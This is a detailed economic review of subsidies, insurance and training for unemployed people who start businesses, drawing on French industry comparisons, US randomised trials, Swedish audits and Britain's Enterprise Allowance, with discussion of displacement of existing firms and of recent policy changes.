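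In what Hombert and colleagues call the selection view, talent varies widely. The people who stayed out are much less able than those who started firms, so insurance brings in few founders, lowers their average quality and barely affects existing firms. In the experimentation view, talent varies little, and risk deters many people who could run a firm as well as existing founders. Insurance then brings in many founders, and their average quality holds up. Existing firms shrink because the new ones compete with them for customers and workers, so in this model a government cannot have many good new firms without losses at existing ones.

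The model also predicts more entry in industries where opening a firm costs little, because the threshold is lower there and more people are just below it.

### Comparing 290 industries

France had no complete count of firms started by unemployed people, so Hombert and colleagues compared industries. In a 2002 survey, 70% of unemployed founders had registered as sole proprietors, compared with 45% of founders who came from a job. They therefore used the share of sole proprietors among new firms before the reform to measure each industry's exposure to it, and split 290 industries into four equal groups. The most exposed quarter included taxi drivers, health-care specialists and personal services, and the least exposed included property developers, film producers and wholesalers. They compared how much firm creation changed in each group between 1999–2001 and 2002–2005.

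The number of new firms rose 14 percentage points more in the most exposed quarter than in the least exposed. In the next most exposed quarter the difference was 8 to 11 points. These two groups gained about 1,000 extra firms a month, compared with a national increase of about 3,500. The 1,000 figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the reform had no effect in the less exposed half of the economy. Using ACCRE records, the researchers estimated that the number of firms started by unemployed people rose by about 3,300 a month between 2002 and 2006, which would account for nearly the whole national increase. But some of those people might have started firms without the reform.

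The largest contributions came from masons, electricians, business consultants, plumbers, shops and estate agents. In most of these trades, one person can start with few tools and no staff.

France had a downturn in 2002, which might have hurt some industries more than others. If the exposed industries had simply recovered better, their total sales would have grown faster, but Hombert and colleagues found that they did not. Firm creation between 2002 and 2006 also rose most where the share of unemployed founders rose most. This pattern held only for founders who claimed ACCRE, who were more likely to have heard about the new insurance, and it did not appear between 1998 and 2002. Another explanation would need a lasting shock that started in 2002 and affected only unemployed founders in these industries, which seems unlikely.

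### Were the extra founders worse?

After the reform, new firms in the most exposed industries did not become more likely to close within two years or less likely to hire, relative to those in the least exposed industries. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an increase in closures of more than 0.6 percentage points, against a normal rate of 16%, and a fall in hiring of more than 2.5 points, against a normal rate of 25%.

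These figures are averages for all new firms, most of which would have opened anyway. To isolate the founders drawn in by the reform, the researchers assumed that they accounted for all of the 14% increase in new firms in the most exposed industries. These founders would then make up 0.14/1.14, or about 12%, of new firms there, so the gap between their closure rate and that of other founders must be about eight times the change in the average. The average fell by 0.9 percentage points, which implies a gap of about 7 points. On this calculation, 10% of the extra founders' firms closed within two years, against 17% of the rest.

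The 10% figure is uncertain because the 0.9-point fall behind it was not statistically significant, and multiplying that fall by eight also multiplies the uncertainty. A closure rate of about 22% among the extra founders would fit the data too. The estimate for hiring also fell by 0.9 points, which by the same method implies that the extra founders were 7 points less likely to take on an employee. That is a large gap when only a quarter of all new firms did so, but it isn't significant either. The estimates suggest that the extra founders were not much worse than the others, but are too imprecise to show that they did better.

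The survey evidence on founders' schooling and plans to hire is weaker. Hombert and colleagues found no decline in either, but they compared founders from 1998 with founders from the first half of 2002, before the publicity campaign. They treated the 2002 survey as "after" data here, although they had used it as the "before" data in their test of unemployed founders.

Some of the new firms might also have been bogus self-employment, so the researchers checked whether more founders had only one or two customers or still worked with their old employer. Both shares rose slightly after the reform, but no more in the exposed industries than elsewhere. Hombert points out in HEC Stories' *Does Unemployment Insurance Stimulate Entrepreneurship?* that the data predate platforms such as Uber, whose drivers he regards as employees in all but name.

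### Jobs lost at existing firms

Hombert and colleagues defined incumbents as firms more than four years old. Among incumbents with five or fewer employees, yearly employment growth fell by 2.2 percentage points in the most exposed industries relative to the least exposed. (Their introduction gives 2.6, but the main tables and the job calculations use 2.2.) These small incumbents employed an average of 5,196 people per industry, so the loss was about 114 jobs per industry a year, or about 8,000 across the most exposed quarter of industries.

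New firms in the same industries created between 9,000 and 24,000 extra jobs a year, depending on how the researchers treated the founder. According to the abstract, new jobs crowd out existing ones "almost one-for-one", which fits the low estimate but not the high one.

| How the new jobs are counted | Jobs created a year | Jobs lost at small incumbents | Lost per 100 created |
|---|---|---|---|
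| Recorded employees only | 9,000 | 8,000 | 89 |
| Recorded employees plus one founder per firm | 24,000 | 8,000 | 33 |

The low estimate is right only if every founder was already on the firm's payroll. Before the reform, just 23% of new firms in these industries recorded any employee after two years, so the count missed most founders. But 24,000 looks too high. The estimates for firm creation imply about 11,000 extra firms a year in these industries, and each can add at most one founder. That would bring the total to about 20,000 jobs, and the 8,000 lost would equal 40% of it.

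The loss is probably undercounted too, because the figure for incumbents covers employees and would miss most owners who closed firms with no one on the payroll. Counting only employees, displacement was close to complete. Counting owners of both new and incumbent firms as well, it was above 40%, though nobody knows how many incumbent owners gave up. The one-half share assumed earlier for the hundred hypothetical founders is within the plausible range.

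The estimate of 8,000 jobs lost a year is imprecise, with a margin of error running from almost no loss to about 16,000. Hombert and colleagues also combined employment at small incumbents and new firms. It grew about 2 points faster in the most exposed industries, but the result was not statistically significant, so they could not rule out that the gains and losses cancelled out.

Another result in the same table is hard to explain as displacement. In the second-least exposed quarter of industries, firm creation did not rise significantly, yet small incumbents' growth fell by 2.4 points, slightly more than in the most exposed quarter. If new firms had caused the losses, the losses should have been smaller where there were fewer new firms. Small firms in the least exposed quarter, the baseline for the other three, may have been doing unusually well for other reasons. In that case, part of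 the 8,000 was not caused by the reform.

Employment at incumbents with more than five employees did not change detectably, which fits the idea that a new one-person plumbing business competes with other tiny plumbing businesses but hardly at all with a large contractor. But these larger incumbents employed about 11,900 people on average in the exposed industries, more than twice as many as the small incumbents. A fall of one percentage point in their growth, well within the margin of error, would have eliminated as many jobs as the small incumbents lost.

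Despite these problems, this is the best measurement of displacement from any start-up support for unemployed people, because it follows firms that never took part.

### The gain from replacing weaker firms

The reform may have raised incomes even if new firms mostly replaced existing jobs, provided the new jobs were more productive. Hombert and colleagues compared new firms two years after opening with small existing firms that were losing workers or closing. Value added per worker, meaning sales minus the cost of materials and services bought in, was about €7,000 a year higher in the new firms. Wages were about €5,200 a year higher, compared with an average wage of about €50,000 including payroll taxes. Both gaps were as large after the reform as before it.

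Moving 8,000 jobs from shrinking firms to new ones would therefore add about €56 million a year to output. The real gain may be smaller, because the comparison excludes new firms that failed within two years and incumbents that were not in trouble, which accounts for part of the gap. The tax records also omit many of the smallest new firms, which can choose a simpler tax regime. The insurance probably attracted these firms in the largest numbers.

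Hombert and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at roughly €350 million, from shorter unemployment and more productive jobs. The unemployment fund paid founders about €100 million. They give a net cost of about €10,000 per job, which seems to be the €100 million divided by about 10,000 jobs.

These gains do not go to the people who bear the losses. New firms don't usually hire the employees that small existing firms let go, and the productivity figures don't show how long those employees take to find other work.

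### Do supported firms last longer?

Other French researchers have studied whether ACCRE helped firms survive. The scheme reached more than 80,000 founders in 2006 and 220,000 in 2010. Redor compared founders who received ACCRE with other founders who had been unemployed or outside the labour force, using four of the surveys that the statistics office conducts every four years on a large sample of new firms.

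| Year of founding | Still open after five years, with ACCRE | Without ACCRE | Founders who came from a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 42.0% | 36.3% | 44.3% |
| 1998 | 59.2% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| 2002 | 53.0% | 49.7% | 58.4% |

(The 1994 survey did not separate ACCRE from other public support.)

Committees at the labour offices judged applicants' plans until 2007, so ACCRE recipients may have had better projects from the start. Redor tried to correct for this using two factors that affected approval but, he argued, not a firm's prospects. Offices approved applications more readily in the second quarter of the year, probably because their budgets had recently been renewed when people applied, and in areas with few vacancies. With this correction, the effect of ACCRE on survival among founders unemployed for less than a year was no longer distinguishable from zero in any of the four surveys.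 Redor concluded that the gap in survival was due to selection.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Redor also tested whether unrecorded traits affected both approval and survival, and found no significant sign that they did. In three of the four surveys, the simpler positive estimate lies within the margin of error of the corrected one. Using local vacancies is also questionable, because founders in areas with few jobs may keep a poor business going for lack of a better option. Redor thought this would matter only if the local job market stayed weak for five years, which does happen in some areas.

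Studies based on matching are more favourable. Crépon and Duguet (2003), in *Bank loans, start-up subsidies and the survival of the new firms*, found that support raised survival among formerly unemployed founders who started in 1994. Duhautois, Redor and Désiage (2015), in *Long Term Effect of Public Subsidies on Start-up Survival and Economic Performance*, followed firms founded in 1998 for eight years and found that those with ACCRE had higher survival rates from the second year to the eighth, whatever their starting capital. In a 2017 study, Redor also found a significant gain for firms founded in 1998 once he included all types of founder. He suggests that only the most capable people applied because the state had just cut the support. If so, the gain comes from selection and would shrink as a scheme grew.

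ACCRE probably did little for the survival of firms that would have opened anyway. But survival studies start from firms that already exist, so they don't measure whether support leads more people to open one. The main effect of the 2002 reform was to increase the number of founders.

### Tighter rules in 2025 and 2026

Insuring founders has become expensive. Unédic, which manages the unemployment fund, spent €2.8 billion supporting them in 2021 (Unédic, 2022). In 2022 it paid €2.4 billion in monthly benefits to people who had declared a new firm and €0.6 billion in lump sums (Unédic, *Indice entrepreneurial français 2023*, 2024). Together these made up 9.2% of its spending that year. The lump sum dates from 2006, when founders could first choose to take half of their remaining benefit in two instalments instead of monthly top-ups, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée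 nationale.

Since April 2025, founders can draw monthly top-ups totalling no more than 60% of their remaining benefit, according to the *Circulaire chômage n° 2025-03 du 1er avril 2025* (2025). Those who have earned nothing from the business can ask a regional committee for more. Founders who choose the lump sum lose the second instalment if they have taken a full-time permanent job. Under either option, they can reclaim the rest of their benefit only if the business has closed.

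A founder with 18 months of benefit left can now draw about 11 months of top-ups. The other seven months remain available if the firm fails, but founders whose firms survive on low earnings have less protection. A founder earning €600 a month after a year has to close the business to recover the remaining benefit, even if it might have grown.

Unions and employers agreed to the changes to limit windfall gains. Unédic's *Impact de la convention d'assurance chômage du 15 novembre 2024* (2025) estimates that the 60% cap will eventually save €840 million a year, about a third of what the monthly payments cost in 2022. Some of the saving will come from people who would have started firms anyway. But if the 2002 insurance encouraged cautious people to start firms, reducing it will probably deter some of them.

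Other support has shrunk too. According to Bpifrance Création, the state investment bank's service for founders, ACCRE (now spelled ACRE) has been limited since January 2026 to founders in a weak economic position. Job seekers still qualify. The exemption now covers at most 25% of social security contributions, according to *La réforme des conditions d'exonération des cotisations forfaitaires* (2026), a notice from CNBF, the lawyers' pension fund.

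A law of 11 June 2026 then shortened the benefit period for people who leave a job by individual agreement with their employer, according to Les entreprises d'insertion (2026), a federation of firms that employ people who have trouble finding work. Founders are more likely than other benefit recipients to have left their jobs this way. In Unédic's 2022 figures, 36% of those drawing monthly top-ups and 41% of those taking the lump sum had done so, against 17% of all benefit recipients. Because the April 2025 cap is a percentage of the remaining benefit, a shorter benefit period also lowers the maximum these founders can draw in top-ups.

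The Comité d'évaluation de la réforme de l'assurance chômage, the official committee that evaluated the 2019–2021 benefit reform, studied high earners whose benefits fell by up to 30% over time. These workers found paid jobs about a month and a half sooner, but on average the cut had no effect on how many started firms. Starting a firm accounted for nearly a third of the group's returns to work. Because the cut applied to high earners whether or not they became founders, it is weak evidence about a cap that applies only to founders.

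## The United States: four randomised trials and a little-used law

The German and French results depend on researchers' estimates of what founders would have done without support. The US Department of Labor instead chose at random who was offered support, in four trials that ran between 1989 and 2017 and enrolled almost 9,000 people. The offers were far smaller than the German subsidy, and two of the trials paid nothing towards founders' living costs.

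### Washington State: benefits as a lump sum

In 1987 the department decided to test start-up support for people on unemployment benefit, who normally have to look for a job. The first trial, the Self-Employment and Enterprise Development demonstration, ran at six sites in Washington State from September 1989 to March 1991. Staff invited new claimants to an introductory meeting, and those still interested applied. Of the applicants, 755 were randomly assigned to the programme and 752 to a control group, which kept its ordinary benefits.

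People in the programme attended four training sessions within a week and drew their usual benefit without having to look for work. Founders who reached five milestones also received their remaining benefits as a lump sum, so someone with 15 weeks left at $200 a week would have received $3,000.

In *First Impact Analysis of the Washington State Self-Employment and Enterprise Development (SEED)*, Benus (1994) reports that after 21 months, people in the programme were 25 percentage points more likely than the control group to be self-employed, and had started about six months sooner. Their business earnings were about $3,000 higher, but their wages were about $2,500 lower because some would otherwise have been in paid jobs, so their net gain was only about $500.

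Jacob Benus, who directed the evaluation, reported the final results in conference proceedings published by the OECD. After 33 months, the programme was still raising business earnings by more than $1,600 a year and lowering wages. Its effect on total earnings was not statistically significant, although people in the programme spent more time in work overall.

*Self Employment Assistance* (Vroman, 1997), a report written for Congress, focuses on 933 Washington participants and controls who resembled the people a later federal law would admit. Among them, the programme raised the share who had ever been self-employed by 28 percentage points at the first interview and 22 at the second. The gap narrowed because some of the control group started businesses later, so the programme partly brought forward start-ups that would have happened anyway. It also created 0.3 extra jobs for other people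 per participant, which none of the other three trials achieved.

Participants drew weekly benefits for 7.7 fewer weeks than the control group. This saved $1,925 per participant in 1990 dollars (a 1990 dollar is worth about $2.50 today). But the lump sums averaged $3,233, so the programme raised benefit spending by $1,308 per participant.

### Massachusetts: weekly benefits and a surprising rise in wages

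Congress ordered a second trial before the first had begun and set two conditions. The state had to pay benefits at regular intervals, not as a lump sum, and it had to repay the unemployment fund if the programme increased total benefit spending. The second condition was one reason Minnesota and Oregon, which the department had also selected, withdrew. Massachusetts went ahead and enrolled about 1,200 people at seven sites between May 1990 and April 1993.

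The programme admitted only claimants likely to use up their whole benefit. The state identified them by statistical profiling, using characteristics such as schooling, occupation and time in the last job. Participants attended a one-day seminar, met a business counsellor and took six two-hour workshops over twelve weeks. They could draw benefit for up to 24 weeks without looking for work.

*Self-employment as a reemployment option*, a review by the Labor Department's evidence clearinghouse, CLEAR, covers results for 521 people after about 19 months. By then, 47.2% of the programme group had been self-employed, compared with 28.6% of the control group. The programme had not significantly raised business earnings, but it had raised wages by an average of $5,364. Participants were no more likely than the control group to have found a paid job, though they had spent 1.3 months longer in one.

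The gain in earnings lasted. Vroman, who compared simple averages, estimates it at about $4,600 a year at both the first and second interviews. Benus reports a gain of nearly $6,000 a year in the final results. Most of the gain came from wages. The evidence on whether participants stayed self-employed is less clear. The gap in the share who had ever been self-employed fell from 17 percentage points to 11, and later Labor Department researchers concluded that the effect on self-employment did not last.

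The programme trained people to run businesses, so it is odd that it succeeded mainly by raising their wages. Vroman suggests that participants gained skills or information that employers valued, and mentions anecdotal evidence of the same thing in Europe. If so, similar training elsewhere should have raised wages too, but the next trial, with more than three times as many people, found no such effect. Massachusetts also fell into recession during its trial, so the advice may have helped more there than it would have in a normal year.

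In *Self-Employment Programs*, the final report on both trials, Benus (1995) judged the two programmes cost-effective for the government and for non-participants. Vroman's figures strongly support this for Massachusetts, where each participant earned an estimated $14,859 more over three years and drew $876 less in benefits. In Washington, participants earned only $1,093 more and drew $1,013 more in benefits. The government also had to pay for their training, so it is hard to see how the government came out ahead there.

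### How few claimants took part

Participants made up 3.6% of eligible claimants in Washington and 1.9% in Massachusetts. Admitting everyone who applied would have increased those shares by only about a quarter. Most claimants never applied, although the states had written to them, offered free training and excused them from looking for work.

Low take-up limits what even an effective programme can do. Of every 10,000 eligible claimants in Washington, about 360 took part. The programme raised the share of participants who had started a business by 25 percentage points, so about 90 of them became founders who would not otherwise have done so by then. In Massachusetts, the programme produced about 35 additional founders per 10,000 eligible claimants. Germany's schemes, which paid much more and were open for years, drew almost 10% of all unemployed people at their height.

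### Project GATE: training without income support

Project GATE (Growing America through Entrepreneurship) tested training by itself. From September 2003 to July 2005, 14 organisations that already advised small businesses in Pennsylvania, Minnesota and Maine offered free training places by lottery. Anyone who wanted to start or improve a business could apply. Of the 4,197 people who entered the lottery, 55% were out of work, 39% were receiving unemployment insurance and 19% were already self-employed.

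Those who won a place had a personal assessment, then some mix of individual advice and classes on subjects such as marketing, accounting and legal risks. These services cost $1,321 a person. The project did not pay participants, though people on unemployment insurance kept their benefits.

Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman (2014), in *Behind the GATE Experiment*, analysed surveys taken 6, 18 and 60 months after the lottery. Some people in the control group found training elsewhere. After six months, 44% of the control group had received some training, compared with 81% of the lottery winners. Winners averaged 15.6 hours of training and the control group 6.6. The economists therefore scaled up the difference in outcomes between the two groups to estimate the effect on people who trained only because they had won a place.

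| Months after the lottery | Control group owning a business | Effect of training on ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35.9% | +13.4 points |
| 18 | 40.9% | +6.9 points, not significant |
| 60 | nearly the same as programme group | none |

The offer of a place raised business ownership at six months by about 5 percentage points, which is the 13.4-point effect of the training itself multiplied by the 37-point gap in training rates.

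The effect at six months was significantly larger for people who had been unemployed at the start, but it had gone by the later surveys. Training made people more likely to write a business plan and to start a firm early, but the extra firms then closed or the control group caught up. Training did not raise sales, the number of employees, business earnings or household income at any point, though the estimates for household income are too imprecise to rule out a large gain or a large loss.

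People in the control group were 4 to 5 percentage points less likely to answer each survey, which could distort the results if, for example, those whose businesses had failed did not reply. Fairlie and colleagues tested this by assuming that the people who did not reply had done better or worse than those who did. The long-run result would change only if the missing lottery winners had done much better than the winners who replied, and the missing controls had done much worse than the controls who replied.

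They also used the control group alone to compare people who had found training elsewhere with people who had not, adjusting for income, credit history, work experience, personality and other recorded traits. Training appeared to help far more than it did in the randomised comparison, because the people who sought it out were already more likely to succeed and the adjustments did not remove that advantage. The German studies rely on the same kind of adjustment. Their subsidy was worth ten times as much as GATE's training, so a larger effect is plausible, but the GATE result is a reason to suspect that some of it comes from selection.

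The official evaluation, *Growing America Through Entrepreneurship* (Benus, Shen and colleagues, 2009), was more favourable, concluding that the benefits exceeded the costs and recommending a similar programme in every state. According to Fairlie and colleagues, however, its own estimate was a net loss to society of $1,891 per person. The evaluators argued that people had under-reported their business earnings and that the estimate left out jobs for employees. They had also filled in missing answers with those of similar respondents and dropped 120 people whose business partners were in the opposite group. Fairlie and colleagues point out that, in the evaluators' appendix, undoing either choice made the estimated gain in business earnings noticeably smaller.

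The two teams agree that the early rise in self-employment did not last. The Labor Department nevertheless called the project a success and paid for a second round, GATE II, for older and rural workers who had lost their jobs. Self-employment rose in both states that evaluators assessed, Virginia and North Carolina, but people stayed self-employed longer only in North Carolina.

### The Self-Employment Training pilot

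After the 2008–09 recession the department tried again with the Self-Employment Training pilot, which was meant to keep founders in business for longer. It ran from 2013 to 2017 in Chicago, Cleveland, Los Angeles and Portland, Oregon. Hock, Anderson and Santillano (2018) reported its results in *Supporting Self-Employment as a Reemployment Strategy*.

Applicants had to be unemployed or underemployed, and to propose a business in a field they knew from work, volunteering or a serious hobby. Past programmes had admitted anyone who met the basic conditions, but the designers added the experience requirement because they had concluded from earlier research that founders who know their product are more likely to succeed. More than 14,000 people registered an interest online. About half of them finished the online orientation, 17% applied, and staff found 80% of the applicants eligible. These 1,981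 people were randomly assigned, 991 to the programme and 990 to the control group.

The people who enrolled were well qualified. More than half had a university degree, compared with about a third of all Americans starting businesses at the time, and 86% had worked in the industry they wanted to enter. About 37% were already self-employed or had recently run a business. Almost 60% were women.

Each participant had a business adviser for 12 months. The adviser met them within two weeks of admission, drew up a plan, checked in every month and could send them to classes or specialists. Participants who had registered a business, finished a business plan and worked satisfactorily with their adviser could receive up to $1,000 for equipment, licences or supplies, but not for rent, salaries or living costs. In Cleveland and Portland, participants on unemployment insurance could also stop looking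 for a job without losing their benefits.

After 18 months, 68% of the programme group and 56% of the control group were self-employed. The difference is large, but most of these people also had a paid job.

| Work at 18 months | Programme group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed only | 32% | 28% |
| Self-employed and in a paid job | 35% | 28% |
| In a paid job only | 24% | 32% |
| Not working | about 9% | about 12% |

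The pilot mainly led people with jobs to run a business on the side. It raised the share of people in any kind of work by only 3 to 4 percentage points, because 88% of the control group was already working. Hock and colleagues point out that this increase still cut joblessness by about a quarter.

The pilot did more to keep founders going than to create new ones. In the programme group, 77% had been self-employed at some point since enrolling, compared with 71% of the control group, a gap half as wide as at 18 months. Participants were more likely to have worked at least 20 hours a week on a business over the previous year (31% against 25%). The gain was largest for people without recent business experience, who may not have known where else to get help.

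The pilot had no measurable effect on earnings from wages, businesses or both combined between months 7 and 18. It did not lead founders to hire anyone, and it did not change how many borrowed money. Hock and colleagues note that many of the businesses were still in their first year, so earnings might have risen later. The control group might equally have caught up, as it did in GATE.

### What might explain the differences

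| | Washington | Massachusetts | GATE | Self-Employment Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could join | new benefit claimants | new claimants likely to use up their benefit | anyone | people short of work who knew their field |
| Money | benefit without job search, then a lump sum | benefit without job search | none | up to $1,000 for start-up costs |
| Last survey | 33 months | 31 months | 60 months | 18 months |
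| Self-employment at last survey | higher | disputed | no effect | 12 points higher |
| Total earnings at last survey | no clear effect | about $4,600 to $6,000 a year higher | no effect | no effect |

Washington gave founders the most money, and it is the only state where business earnings and hiring both rose. That fits the idea that unemployed founders lack capital. The other results fit too, since $1,000 for supplies changed neither hiring nor earnings, and training without money had no detectable effect after a few years. But Washington also differed in its training, its economy and the people it admitted. Even there, founders as a group ended up no better off than the control group, because they gave up wages to run their businesses.

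Exempting participants from looking for work may matter too. Hock and colleagues found consistent gains in Cleveland and Portland, the two cities where participants could get this exemption, but not in Chicago or Los Angeles. In Portland, however, the control group could get the same exemption through a state programme, so it can't easily explain the gap between the groups there. Unemployment was also lower in Cleveland and Portland. Hock and colleagues do not claim to know why results differed between cities, and with only a few hundred people in each, chance could account for much of the difference.

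Fairlie and colleagues found that GATE's effect faded for the unemployed too, so admitting people who already had jobs or businesses doesn't seem to have hidden a lasting benefit for those without work. Selecting people by experience, as the Self-Employment Training pilot did, may have helped more. At 18 months, being offered a place raised self-employment by 12 percentage points in that pilot, compared with about 2 or 3 in GATE. But the pilot's personal adviser and grant could explain the difference just as well.

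The trials can't show what the money does by itself, because each tested a whole package against nothing. To find out, a government would have to randomly assign applicants to receive the lump sum, the training or both. The department did not do this with unemployed founders in any of the four trials. Comparing results across the trials is a weak substitute, since there are only four, spread over almost 30 years and several labour markets.

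The trials do provide firmer evidence on the size of the effects. None of the last three found a lasting rise in business earnings, and the only large gain in total earnings came from paid jobs. German matching studies, by contrast, estimate that the start-up subsidy raised employment by 14 to 22 percentage points. The results don't contradict each other, because German founders received around €13,000 and a year or more of support, but nobody has tested an offer that generous in a randomised trial.

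### The Self-Employment Assistance law

The first results from Washington and Massachusetts persuaded Congress to act before the trials had finished. In December 1993, the law that put the North American Free Trade Agreement into effect also allowed states to set up Self-Employment Assistance programmes. Congress chose the Massachusetts model, partly because Washington's lump sums had increased spending. The permission was due to expire after five years, but Congress made it permanent in 1998.

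A founder in the programme receives a weekly allowance equal to their unemployment benefit, for as long as the benefit would have lasted. They don't have to look for a job or be ready to take one, and the state does not deduct business earnings from the allowance. They must work full-time on the business and take part in approved training or counselling.

To avoid extra costs to the unemployment fund, the law lets states admit only people whom profiling identifies as likely to use up their benefits anyway. It also caps participants at 5% of benefit recipients and bars states from paying for training with unemployment insurance money.

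Profiling selects people for their poor job prospects, whether or not they have a good business idea, and state staff told researchers that it shuts out people who would do well. It also does not guarantee that the programme costs nothing. The U.S. Department of Labor's *A Study of the Self-Employment Assistance Program* (2017) found that participants in New York and Oregon claimed about 23 weeks of benefit on average, compared with 14 to 20 weeks for similar claimants. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups, since participants were not chosen at random.

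#### Why so few states run it

Ten states had passed laws by early 1996, but only five were running a programme in late 1997, and California had enrolled three people. Kosanovich and Fleck (2001), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Self-Employment Assistance (SEA) Programs*, found that eight states had set up a programme by 1999 and seven were continuing it. No state had joined since Congress made the law permanent. Isaacs (2012), in *The Self-Employment Assistance (SEA) Program*, a Congressional Research Service report with later updates, listed two states whose active programmes had no participants in 2013 and three that had passed a law but never set up a programme. The research firm Mathematica, which carried out the 2017 study, counted six active programmes at the end of 2015.

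Vroman asked officials in five states why they had not gone ahead. All five states already supported self-employment through job-training programmes for laid-off workers, which had simpler rules and did not require profiling. Officials in Rhode Island and Minnesota also mentioned the cost of training founders, which the state would have had to cover from existing job-training funds or other sources. The programme also needed new procedures and reports for a small number of people. In Washington, employers opposed it because they feared it would cost the unemployment fund money. No strong interest group was pushing for it in any of the states. By 2017 researchers were hearing much the same, including that programmes had started and survived where a particular official championed them, and that staff spent more time on each founder than on an ordinary claimant.

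Demand was low as well. In 1996 New York had the largest programme, and its 2,195 participants equalled 0.4% of the people who started drawing benefit that year. Delaware's share was 0.06%. Participation has never come close to the 5% limit. Between January 2013 and June 2015, 0.3% of claimants in New York and 1.0% in Oregon applied. Nationally, close to 5,000 people entered over that period, or about 2,000 a year. Goldman Sachs has counted more than twice that yearly number of AI-attributed layoffs in an average month.

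The people who do join are more like the office workers now losing jobs to AI than like typical claimants. In New York in 1996, 47% of participants came from professional, technical and managerial work, compared with 18% of all claimants. Among New Yorkers whom profiling had made eligible, 1.6% of those with some education beyond high school took part, compared with 0.3% of those who had not finished high school.

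Fewer than a third of the participants who answered New York's survey had a business operating at any point in their first year. Of those running one in the first quarter, 40% were still running it three quarters later. Few participants replied to these surveys, and Vroman warned in 1997 that those who reply have probably done better than the rest.

Washington State, where the first trial took place, set up its own programme in 2008. *Self-Employment Assistance Program Net Impact Study* (Avilés, Bordelon and colleagues, 2015) compared 2,333 people who joined by 2012 with about 245,000 eligible people who did not. Before the programme existed, 16.5% of future participants had already reported business income, against 5.0% of the others, so a plain comparison would have overstated its effect. The study instead compared each person's results before and after, which removes fixed differences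 of this kind. It found no overall effect on business income, although participants' firms were 13% more likely to survive. After leaving the programme, participants also drew about $2,850 a year less in benefits, a figure that excludes benefits received during it.

#### The programme in 2026

*Unemployment Benefits Could Help You Boss Up* (Michelle, 2026) reports that laid-off workers in "several states" can still collect benefits while starting a business. Hock and colleagues named Delaware, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New York and Oregon as the states with active programmes in 2018. It is unclear whether all five still have one or whether other states have added one. If the list has not changed, most Americans who lose a job to AI live in states without a programme.

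Congress has shown new interest in the programme. WGMD's *NO BOSS Act Introduced to Help Laid-Off Workers Start Businesses* (2026) reports on a bipartisan bill to modernise it, and the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a broader unemployment insurance bill, includes a section on the programme.

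## Sweden and Britain: asking founders and competitors what the subsidy changed

American officials used lotteries to learn what start-up support changed. In Sweden and Britain, evaluators relied much more on asking founders whether they would have started a firm without the money and how it affected their competitors. These answers are cheap to collect but hard to check, and the evaluators did not survey the competitors.

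### Two Swedish audits with different results

Sweden has paid unemployed people to start businesses since 1984. The grant replaces unemployment benefit for up to six months. Caliendo's review, *Start-up subsidies for the unemployed*, puts the average payment at between €32 and €82 a day before tax, with less for people who have been out of work longer. The employment service must expect the business to earn enough to give its owner lasting work. Riksrevisionen, the national audit office, reported in 2008 that just over 10,000 people a year had entered the programme since 1999. The programme cost SEK 932 million a year, or roughly SEK 90,000 per founder.

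The auditors judged the grant a success. Over four years, 85% of recipients left the employment service for regular work, compared with 63% of a comparison group, and recipients spent about half as long registered there. But while recipients were 46% more likely than the comparison group to be off the register two years after the grant, they were only 20% more likely after four years.

The grant also did well against job subsidies. *Self-employment grants vs. subsidized employment* (Carling and Gustafson, 1999) compared 9,043 founders with 14,142 employees in state-subsidised jobs. The risk of becoming unemployed again was more than twice as high after a subsidised job, but only for workers of Swedish origin.

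The Swedish National Audit Office was less enthusiastic in *Support for starting up a business* (2019). It again found that the grant reduced unemployment, but the effect on employment was weak, participants' incomes stayed low for many years, and they were more likely to end up with debts they could not repay. The Swedish government (Regeringen), summarising the audit for parliament, reported that the effect on income at the end of the follow-up was zero for men and negative for women. Results were also worse for people born abroad. *Gender differences in active labour market policy* (Månsson and Delander, 2011) had found that women in the programme did better than unemployed people outside it, but less well than similar men who took the grant.

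The two audits don't necessarily conflict. A founder who works long hours for little money and borrows to keep going has left the unemployment register, so that person mostly counts as a success under the 2008 measure. The German subsidy raised founders' earnings by several hundred euros a month, so low incomes are not inevitable. But the Swedish results are a reason to distrust any evaluation based only on who is still claiming benefit.

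### What Swedish founders knew about their competitors

Sweden's rule against distorting competition does not apply where labour-market policy justifies an exception. This gives caseworkers a lot of discretion, and they had little evidence to guide them. Governments mentioned displacement in their budget bills between 1997 and 2008, but Riksrevisionen found that the employment service had not evaluated the grant's effects since 2001. Nearly half of the founders Riksrevisionen surveyed fully or partly disagreed that the service had followed up on how their business was doing.

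The auditors hired researchers to estimate displacement from official records, but the researchers could not produce a reliable figure, so the auditors relied on their survey instead.

Just over a quarter of founders said the grant had given them an advantage over competitors. The auditors did not take this as proof of serious harm, since the money mainly covered living costs. They were more concerned about local markets with few firms, especially in services, where wages make up most of the cost and a founder living on the grant can most easily undercut competitors. About 63% of founders sold in a local market, and 23% of those, or about one founder in seven overall, described that market as weak, which the auditors thought might mean that it had few firms.

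These answers are a poor measure of displacement. A founder with no price advantage can still take customers from existing firms by being closer or doing better work, and one with a large advantage may mostly serve people who used to do without. The share reporting an advantage could therefore be higher or lower than the share of sales that came from other firms. New owners also rarely know where their customers went before, and they have little reason to report harm to competitors when the rules forbid it. Asking customers where they used to buy, or tracking the sales of nearby firms, would have measured displacement better.

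### Britain's Enterprise Allowance

In the early 1980s, unemployed people in Britain who earned more than 75p in a day lost that day's benefit, so anyone whose business started slowly was better off staying unemployed. The Enterprise Allowance Scheme removed this obstacle. The government piloted it in 1982 and extended it to the whole country in August 1983. It paid £40 a week for a year to people who had been out of work for at least 13 weeks, had £1,000 to invest, which they could borrow, and would work full-time in the business. Officials did not assess the business idea, and anyone who met the conditions had a right to the money. Michael Scott, a professor of entrepreneurial studies, describes the scheme in the OECD's *Self-Employment Programmes for the Unemployed* (1995).

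With unemployment at about three million in the mid-1980s, the scheme grew from 27,600 entrants in 1983–84 to a peak of 106,300 in 1987–88. The number of entrants rose by 45% in 1986–87, after the government cut the waiting period from 13 weeks to eight. By 1991, 565,700 people had joined, according to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament. The allowance did not rise with benefits, so it went from £15 a week more than a single person's unemployment benefit in 1982 to £1.40 less by April 1991.

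Even at this size, the scheme never covered more than about 5% of the unemployed. Lehmann (1993) used national statistics to study how fast people left unemployment, and found that the scheme played only a minor role (*The effectiveness of the restart programme and enterprise allowance scheme*).

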